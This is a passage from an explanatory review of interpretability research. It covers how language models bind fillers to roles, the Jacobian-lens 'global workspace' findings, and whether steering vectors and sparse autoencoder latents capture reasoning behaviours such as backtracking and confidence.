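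Let the biter role be (1, 0) and the victim role (0.6, 0.8).

| Sentence | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Man bites dog | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

Taking the dot product of each row with (1, −0.75) recovers the biter, because this vector has a dot product of 1 with the biter role and 0 with the victim role. The result is (1, 0), the vector for "dog", in "dog bites man" and (0, 1), the vector for "man", in "man bites dog". Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

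A filler vector with 1,000 entries and a role vector with 10 would make a grid of 10,000 numbers, more than most activation vectors contain. A model could compress the grid with a fixed linear map. Binding a filler to a given role then means multiplying the filler by a matrix specific to that role, so the second and third remedies are closely related.

### Echoes and missing features

If models do bind concepts in these ways, a sparse autoencoder could give a misleading list of their features. Suppose a model has m features and stores pairs as x + Ay. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that a dictionary would then contain about 2m directions, because each feature v would appear again as an "echo feature" Av. With tensor products, the number of possible directions rises to m², one for each pair of features. Many pairs would be too rare for a dictionary to learn, so it might have latents for "inspiring"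 and "architecture" but none for the two together.

Echoes could also be one reason why the best directions for reading and steering differ, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. For example, attention might add a copy of the previous token's activation, transformed by A, to the current one. If v stands for toxic content, Av then stands for toxic content in the previous token. A probe fitted at a harmless last word such as "the" would find Av. But if later layers rely mostly on v, subtracting Av would do little to make the text less toxic.

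A transformer can also bind concepts across tokens. One token's activation might hold the position of another token (a pointer), or two tokens might share an identifier, as linked records in a database do. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence for both from earlier experiments. Identifiers are especially hard to capture in a dictionary of features, because they only need to match each other and so could be arbitrary vectors that differ from one text to the next.

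Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that much of this is speculative, but they suggest testing it by looking for a single matrix that maps many latents in a dictionary onto their apparent duplicates.

### Fillers and roles as a unifying account

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that tensor products explain several findings that researchers usually credit to the linear representation hypothesis. In their account,

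activation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f₁ ⊗ r₁ is the tensor product of the first filler and its role, W is a linear map and b is an offset. They fitted the vectors, W and b to reproduce the activations of existing networks.

Zhang and McCoy started with small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The formula explained 94% of the variance in the networks' memory. When they replaced the memory with the formula's output, the networks still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time. They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models and over 60% in three language models, measured at the full stop.

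Several familiar results follow from the formula. Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" changes only one term, so the representation shifts by the same vector in every sentence. A linear probe for the subject undoes W and then extracts the filler, as in the example with the dog. A sparse autoencoder can have one latent for each pair of filler and role. Zhang and McCoy built probes and autoencoders directly from the fitted formula. The probes were about as accurate as separately trained ones, and the autoencoders explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained ones.

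They also tested the formula inside language models, using prompts in which the model had to recall the subject of an earlier sentence. Researchers normally change the answer by copying an activation from a run with a different subject. Adding the difference the formula predicts instead had almost exactly the same effect, with a correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three models.

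These results are weaker evidence for shared fillers than they seem. In the sequence experiments, the filler vectors had 64 entries for only 20 numbers, and the role vectors had 64 entries for nine roles. With so many more entries than fillers or roles, W can map each pair to any vector. The formula would fit just as well if "7 in first place" and "7 in third place" had unrelated directions. Unrelated directions would also produce the parallel steps, probes and latents. Better evidence comes from an exploratory test in which the formula also worked for pairs of filler and role missing from its training data. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles in advance and used only fixed patterns, so the account remains untested on sentences of varying structure.

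### Finding a fact by its order

Binding each name to a role isn't enough when a text states several facts. "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." has two people who love and two who are loved. If a model added all four bindings together, the sum would be the same as for "Alice loves David. Carol loves Bob." Smolensky describes the same limit for two-letter strings. A transformer can avoid the problem by leaving each fact at its own tokens and attending back to it when needed, but it then needs a way to select the right fact.

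One might expect it to search for the name in the question. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that models use the order in which the text mentions the facts. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from what Alice eats to what Bob eats. The average change over many texts is the ordinal vector. Zhou's hypothesis is that, in certain layers,

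activation ≈ c + aₚ

where c depends on the text and aₚ is an "address" for the fact in position p, which is the same in every text.

The table shows that the vector reversed when the two facts were swapped, as expected if the model represented the question by the order of the facts. If it had used Bob's name, the vector would have kept pointing the same way. The last two rows come from texts with four facts, where Zhou added an ordinal vector without changing the question and counted how often the model gave the answer from the intended fact.

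| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the change for new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine after reversing the facts | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Intended answer, lists of facts | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Intended answer, short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

Random vectors of the same length produced the intended answer at most 0.01% of the time in the lists. Another test separated the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but is in the second fact. In all three models, the activation for a question about such a person was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

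The addresses explained only part of the variation between questions, 66% in Qwen and 29% in Gemma, and the texts were simple. The effect also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the vector produced the intended answer 44% of the time at layer 22 and never at layer 23, where the activation increasingly holds the answer itself. During the training of another model, OLMo-2-7B, questions were at first organised as if by name, and later by order of mention.

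Researchers can add the ordinal vector like any steering vector, but it doesn't stand for a concept. If a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth.", adding the vector to a question about Petra should produce "amaranth". With another list, the same vector produces whatever the second fact mentions, so the model's answers have nothing in common that someone could use to label the direction.

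### Unspoken intermediate steps

Some questions require a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers looked for such concepts with a method they call the Jacobian lens.

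The lens finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. If one adds a small vector δ to an activation in some layer, the final vector changes by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian). The score of token y therefore changes by

γ(y) · Jδ = (Jᵀγ(y)) · δ

so Jᵀγ(y) is the direction that most raises the score for a given length of δ. The researchers averaged J over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later positions. The averaging picks out directions that make the model more likely to say a word at some point, in many contexts, rather than directions that happen to produce it in one text.

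In the middle layers, the direction for "spider" was active. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

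Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case both swaps should work in the same layers. The steps also appeared in order when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The most active direction was first the one for 21, then 42, then 49.

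A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They failed mainly when the original concept's direction was already weak before the swap, which was most common for numbers.

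### What lies outside these directions

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer. They compare it to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, a proposed mechanism by which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The rest seemed to include much of the grammatical and other low-level information.

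The J-space matters more for reasoning than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers also computed vectors for intermediate concepts without the lens, using differences in mean activations, and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part, which held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the J-space indirectly.

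Other tasks depended little on the J-space. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Swapping character counts changed the model's answer about the length of a line but not where it broke lines in its own text. Removing the ten most active directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to near zero but had almost no effect on tasks such as classifying sentiment. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell less when the model could write out its steps.

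The lens is designed to find directions that affect words, so those directions should be expected to affect what a model reports. The results for unspoken steps and for tasks that don't use the J-space are more informative. The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, so some concepts outside the J-space may play a similar role to those inside it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, the reviewer thought the lens had found something significant but warned that it is easy to read too much into explanations devised after the results are known.

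### Linear contents, nonlinear steps

Anthropic's researchers point out that a list of active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", doesn't show how the concepts are bound together. Successfully swapping one concept for another doesn't show how the model gets from one step to the next either. A linear map may be enough for a single fixed relation. For example, Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023) fitted one from musicians to their instruments in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. But some steps can't be linear, even if every concept they combine is represented as a direction.

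In one of the workspace experiments, for example, Sonnet 4.5 saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and learned that the last result had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat the last choice if happy and switch if sad. Directions for "repeat" or "switch" became active before it answered, and swapping them reversed its choice.

Suppose the model made this decision by addition, so that its score for A minus its score for B was p + q, where p depends only on the previous choice and q only on the plan. To choose correctly after either letter, it would need

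| Previous choice | Plan | Correct choice | p + q must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repeat | A | positive |
| B | switch | A | positive |
| A | switch | B | negative |
| B | repeat | B | negative |

The first two rows contain both values of p and both values of q, and so do the last two, so the two pairs have the same total. That total can't be both positive and negative. Something nonlinear, such as an MLP or the multiplication of activations in attention, has to combine the plan with the previous choice. Researchers can replace "repeat" with "switch" by changing a vector, but no fixed addition to the scores can favour B after A and A after B, as "switch" requires.

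## Reasoning behaviours as directions

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, may try an approach, check the result, write "Wait" and try another. Researchers call this switch backtracking, and they have looked for directions behind it and similar behaviours in much the same way as they did for flattery.

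The results bear on three claims. The first is that a direction triggers a kind of step, so that adding it to the activations makes the model backtrack more often, for example. Counting steps in steered traces tests only this claim. The second is that a direction tracks a state such as confidence, so that the activation along it rises and falls with the model's confidence. Testing this requires measurements from unsteered runs. The third is that directions constitute the ability to reason, so that they account for the model's success at solving problems rather than just switching on something else that does. Testing this requires at least a measure of accuracy.

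### Triggering a step

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* tests the first claim on three small models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's traces (distillation). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, such as probability, spatial reasoning and lateral thinking. The models produced a trace for each task, and GPT-4o split the traces into passages and labelled each one as restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking. For example, in a trace for a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map), GPT-4o labelled the sentence that began "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking.

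Distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per task, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models, and used a larger share of them to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples. Both kinds of model used similar shares to restate the task and make deductions, so the steering tests excluded those two behaviours.

To compute each behaviour's difference in means, they compared the labelled passages with the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage, where the model may decide to begin the step. To choose a layer, they estimated the effect of adding the vector u to an activation a as

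change in predictions ≈ u · ∂L/∂a

where L measures how far the next-token predictions move. In the distilled Llama model, the effect was largest in layer 12 of 32 for every behaviour they steered, leaving aside the earliest layers, where the vectors resembled those of individual tokens.

On 50 unseen tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of the reasoning trace that showed the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting them reduced it. This is good evidence that the directions trigger these steps, even though GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages. The researchers did not measure how many tasks the models solved, so the results don't show whether the vectors affect ability. Most of the vectors had low cosine similarity with each other, although uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately.

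### A backtracking direction from the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the backtracking direction already exists in a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to reason. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version on the same 300 traces and computed a difference in means from each at layer 10. The best vectors came from tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

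The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the distilled model's own vector did, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The direction therefore exists before reasoning training but has a different effect in the base model. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept, which the distilled model has learned to use as a cue for backtracking.

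The vector does not work by directly raising the score of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues took its dot products with the unembedding vectors of "wait" and "but", and found no notable increase. Vectors from later layers did promote these words directly, but steered less well. The remaining layers could still turn the vector into the word "wait" without any real change in the model's approach, and the main measure in these experiments was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Random noise also raised that share, though much less than the vector did.

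The same direction triggers backtracking in this one model, but it failed as a detector of backtracking. In unsteered traces, its reading was positive across much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without a positive reading or carried on despite one. Steering with the direction also worked only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several cues that together lead the model to backtrack.

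### Confidence and commitment

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested both triggering and tracking in three models with 32 billion parameters. It looked at the points where a model proposes an answer and can either stop or continue. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

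The researchers computed a confidence direction and a commitment direction. To measure confidence, they interrupted the reasoning trace after a proposed answer, added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. The confidence direction is the difference in mean activations between answers with high and low ratings. The commitment direction is the same difference between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones, after which it continued.

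For each direction, the table shows the difference in two outcomes between adding the vector and subtracting it. The outcomes are the probability that the next word is a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But", and the confidence rating.

| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word | Confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
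| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |

Both directions control backtracking about equally well, but in the layers around the confidence direction's best one, their average cosine was only 0.028 and the highest was 0.122. They are almost orthogonal. There is nothing contradictory about this. Let x be the reading along the confidence direction and y the reading along the commitment direction, and suppose that later layers compute

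backtracking score = 2 − x − y
confidence rating = 5 + 2x

Raising either x or y makes backtracking less likely, but only x changes the rating. Any vector that raises x + y will make backtracking less likely, so a search for "the backtracking direction" can return many different vectors.

The two directions seem to do different things, judging by the tokens they promote. In Olmo, the confidence direction promotes words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction promotes "However" and "But" at one end and the start of the marker that closes the trace at the other, so it may work largely by promoting particular tokens.

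Cheng and colleagues tested whether the confidence direction tracks behaviour by comparing readings along it in unsteered traces with whether the model stopped. The rank correlation was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, higher than for the models' own confidence ratings (0.33 and 0.26). It was zero in the distilled model, even though that model's backtracking and ratings responded most to steering with this direction. The size of a steering effect is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction tracks what the model goes on to do. The reading did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models, so it was not meaningless in the distilled model.

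Steering every token after an early proposal shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Steering in the other direction added about 2,500 tokens. Steering from the start shortened traces by 8% to 20% but lowered Olmo's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 80.8% to 75.8%. A model that becomes confident too early may skip backtracking it needs. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but gave up much of the reduction in length.

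Inserting a confident sentence after a proposed answer made the models finish soon afterwards more often than steering at a single token did. The sentence can trigger this behaviour without containing the model's ability to reason. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that successful steering with their vectors doesn't guarantee that models naturally use the direction in this way.

### Is reasoning itself one direction?

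A more ambitious idea is that a single direction separates reasoning from remembering. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Nabi gave the model 200 mathematical problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

At layer 18, the difference in means classified 99.75% of the prompts correctly, matching a probe that could use all 1,024 dimensions. In every layer, a randomly chosen mathematical problem had a higher reading than a randomly chosen factual question at least 99% of the time. Nabi computed a new direction for each layer, so these results don't show that the same direction runs through all of them.

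Nabi then compared the model with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The two groups were still almost perfectly separable, but the directions had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new differences in means averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. Separately trained probes gave nearly the same figures. A direction computed before training is therefore an unreliable reference afterwards, which matters for training methods that keep such a direction fixed.

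The change may have less effect in practice than expected from the cosines. Along the old direction, the gap between the new group averages is the full gap times the cosine, so a cosine of 0.45 leaves 45% of it. If the groups are far apart, that could be enough to distinguish them.

The direction also probably has little to do with reasoning. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained could tell mathematical problems from trivia questions 96% of the time, because the two use different vocabulary. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating these two groups of tasks rather than as a general axis of reasoning. Nabi did not test whether changing the direction affects the model.

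### Sparse autoencoder latents for reasoning

Several groups have used sparse autoencoders to find reasoning features without first choosing a list of behaviours. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced the first public sparse autoencoders for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein studied much smaller Pythia models. They found that copying latents from runs with written-out reasoning into runs without it made the answer more likely.

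The most detailed positive case comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 19 of the distilled Llama model. To pick out latents for reasoning, they compared R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the traces and seemed to mark reasoning. They then scored each latent as

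score = s₁ × H^0.7 − s₂

Here s₁ is the latent's share of all activation near the ten words, s₂ is its share elsewhere, and H is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the latent responds evenly to all ten words. The researchers inspected the top 200 latents and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Amplifying some of these latents improved accuracy. The best one raised the score on a 30-problem competition from 16 correct answers (53.3%) to 20 (66.7%). Another raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematical problems from 93.2% to 94.0% and made the traces about 20% longer. These results support the claim about ability, but only weakly. The competition gain was just four problems, and part of the gain on the larger set could be luck, because the researchers had picked nine of the ten latents in this test for doing well on that set. Longer reasoning doesn't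 fully explain the gains either, since the latent with the largest gain made traces slightly shorter.

Galichin and colleagues found no close match for any of the 46 latents in a dictionary for the base model, and concluded that the features emerge during reasoning training. This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding, in the same pair of models, that the base model has a backtracking direction. But a dictionary can miss features that the model has. Even when Galichin and colleagues adapted the base dictionary to the reasoning model and its traces, at most 60% of the 46 latents reappeared.

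Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained a dictionary on activations at the ends of steps instead of at every token. They averaged several latents for reflection, which means re-examining earlier steps, into one direction w of length 1 and removed it from the activation h:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Removing the direction made the model reflect less, and strengthening it made the model reflect more. Removal is better evidence than addition that the model uses the direction. But the latents came from the final layer, where removing a direction may simply suppress certain words. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the model has to convert a point to polar coordinates, and the interventions changed the length of the trace but not the answer. Galichin and colleagues illustrate their own method with the same problem, and steering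 again lengthened the trace without changing the answer.

### Inserting the cue without the reasoning

Latents chosen because they respond near "wait" may only detect the word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might favour such cues. With the penalty λ = 0.2 used earlier, an SAE lowers each strength by 0.1 and sets anything below 0.1 to zero. Suppose a reasoning trace contains a cue of strength 1 along one direction, and also variation of total length 1 spread equally over 400 orthogonal directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. Each of those 400 directions then has a strength of 0.05. The SAE keeps the cue at 0.9 and sets the rest to zero, although the two parts were equally large. This example treats reasoning as random variation over many directions, which is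 a strong simplification, so it shows only that the problem can arise.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each latent most strongly into web text that contained no reasoning. This raised activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations for between 45% and 90% of the latents. That threshold is low, especially since they tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest effect. With a threshold of 0.8, the range in their main results was 23% to 66%.

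In one of the dictionaries, from Galichin and colleagues, 77% of the candidates responded on one dataset and 59% on the other, though these candidates may not include the 46 latents that Galichin and colleagues had checked by hand.

For 248 latents that passed this test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to work out what each one detected and to construct two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning traces that kept the content but did not activate it. All 248 failed this second test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

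The result undermines labelling a latent "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning traces. It is weaker evidence that the models have no features for particular kinds of reasoning step. The definition requires a latent to respond to reasoning in general, which a good latent for backtracking would not do. The word "wait" is also evidence that a writer is reconsidering, so a latent for reconsidering might correctly respond when someone inserts it. A determined search could also find counterexamples for latents that represent less controversial concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responds weakly to other bridges.

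Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three latents in Gemma-3-12B. None improved accuracy on either of two benchmarks, and one reduced it from 37.9% to 13.6% on a set of science questions. Galichin and colleagues steered different latents in a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a latent's association with reasoning text evidently doesn't guarantee that amplifying it will produce the gains they found. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model spreads its reasoning over many latents or represents it nonlinearly.

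### Reasoning as a path

If no single direction represents reasoning, the order of a model's activations may reveal more than any single activation. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats an argument as a path through activation space. The researchers had GPT-5 write arguments from 30 logical templates, each with 8 to 16 steps, and rewrite every argument for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then ran each argument through a model and averaged the model's final-layer activations over the tokens of each step.

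This gives one point yₜ per step. The "velocity" is yₜ − yₜ₋₁, and the "curvature" is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three points. The table shows how similar the paths were in Qwen3 0.6B when two arguments had the same logic, topic or language. The figures are cosine similarities for position and velocity, and correlations for curvature.

| Quantity | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
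|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Velocity, steps in random order | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps in random order | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Position mostly reflects the language, while velocity and curvature reflect the logic more than anything else. Five other models, including one with 8 billion parameters, gave similar figures.

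A simple additive model predicts much of this pattern. Suppose each point on the path is yₜ = topic + language + sₜ, where sₜ depends on the step. Subtracting each point from the next cancels the topic and language, leaving a velocity of sₜ − sₜ₋₁. If sₜ is partly the same in every version of an argument, the velocities will be similar. The linear representation hypothesis could therefore describe the points even if no single direction describes the path.

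It is less clear that sₜ represents logic. Each set of arguments with the same logic consists of rewrites of one template, so their steps probably also share sentence types and relative lengths, such as a conditional followed by a short conclusion. Shuffling the steps removes this similarity as well as the logical one, so the control doesn't separate the two. A velocity cosine of 0.17 is also low in absolute terms.

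Zhou and colleagues restrict their claims to how models read arguments. They didn't examine model-generated traces or relate the shape of a path to the accuracy of an answer. Their study is evidence that activations track the structure of an argument in some way, but not that models solve problems by following such a path.

### Giving a base model the right timing

The most direct test of ability is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, in which Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models perform like reasoning models by steering alone. Several of these researchers also worked on the first steering study above.

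1. They trained very small sparse autoencoders on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's traces. These had only 5 to 15 latents, which served as categories of reasoning step. In one model, five training runs from different starting points found 93% of the same latents, far more than large dictionaries usually share.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. They used the places where the two models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
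3. To solve a new problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, the system writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model continues with that category's vector added.

The researchers measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that this combination closed:

gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

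The table gives results for four of the nine pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematical problems.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
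| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, while changing only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the four distilled models, the paper reports 11%, the average over two of the benchmarks. Including the third lowers it to 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model can already perform, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They say the low figure for distilled models could instead mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

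That conclusion fits the results of Ward and colleagues, who couldn't make Llama-3.1-8B backtrack by steering it. In this later study, steering the same base model towards its distilled version closed essentially none of the gap between the two on any benchmark.

Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs show that the vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than without steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the large model and none for the small one.

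A handful of fixed vectors can restore much of a model's lost accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a change in the style of a trace. But the method also needs the complete reasoning model, which reads the text at every token and determines where to steer and in which category. The base model, with all its nonlinear layers, then carries out each step. Venhoff and colleagues expect the rule for when to use each kind of step to be hard to break down into linear features. Their experiment supports the idea that directions can trigger useful steps at the right time, but it doesn't show that either the timing or the steps can be reduced to directions.

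### From a changed trace to linear reasoning

The argument that reasoning is linear because steering changes it needs several premises, which papers seldom state together.

1. Adding a vector changes how often a model takes a certain kind of step.
2. If adding a vector produces a kind of step, the model represents that kind of step as this vector.
3. If a model represents a kind of step as a vector, the computation within the step is linear.
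4. Reasoning consists of such steps.

The first premise is well supported for backtracking, uncertainty and reflection. The second is unreliable, since two nearly orthogonal vectors control backtracking equally well, and the base model's vector can trigger backtracking even though it doesn't track when backtracking occurs.

The third premise is false. Suppose a model has written 3 × 4 = 12. If the component of its activation along v is above 1, it multiplies the numbers again, and otherwise it stops. Adding v makes it redo the multiplication, whether the problem is 3 × 4 or 6 × 8. But multiplication isn't linear, because doubling both numbers quadruples the product. The vector is also the same for both problems, so it can't contain either answer. A linear direction can trigger any kind of computation, so steering shows only what triggers the computation, not how it works.

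The fourth premise leaves out the order of the steps. When Venhoff and colleagues chose the wrong vectors from the same set, or applied them at the wrong moments, most of the benefit disappeared. One could test whether linear probes can determine the timing by using them on the base model's activations in place of the reasoning model. If accuracy rose by a similar amount, directions would be enough to determine when to take each kind of step, though the base model would still have to carry it out.
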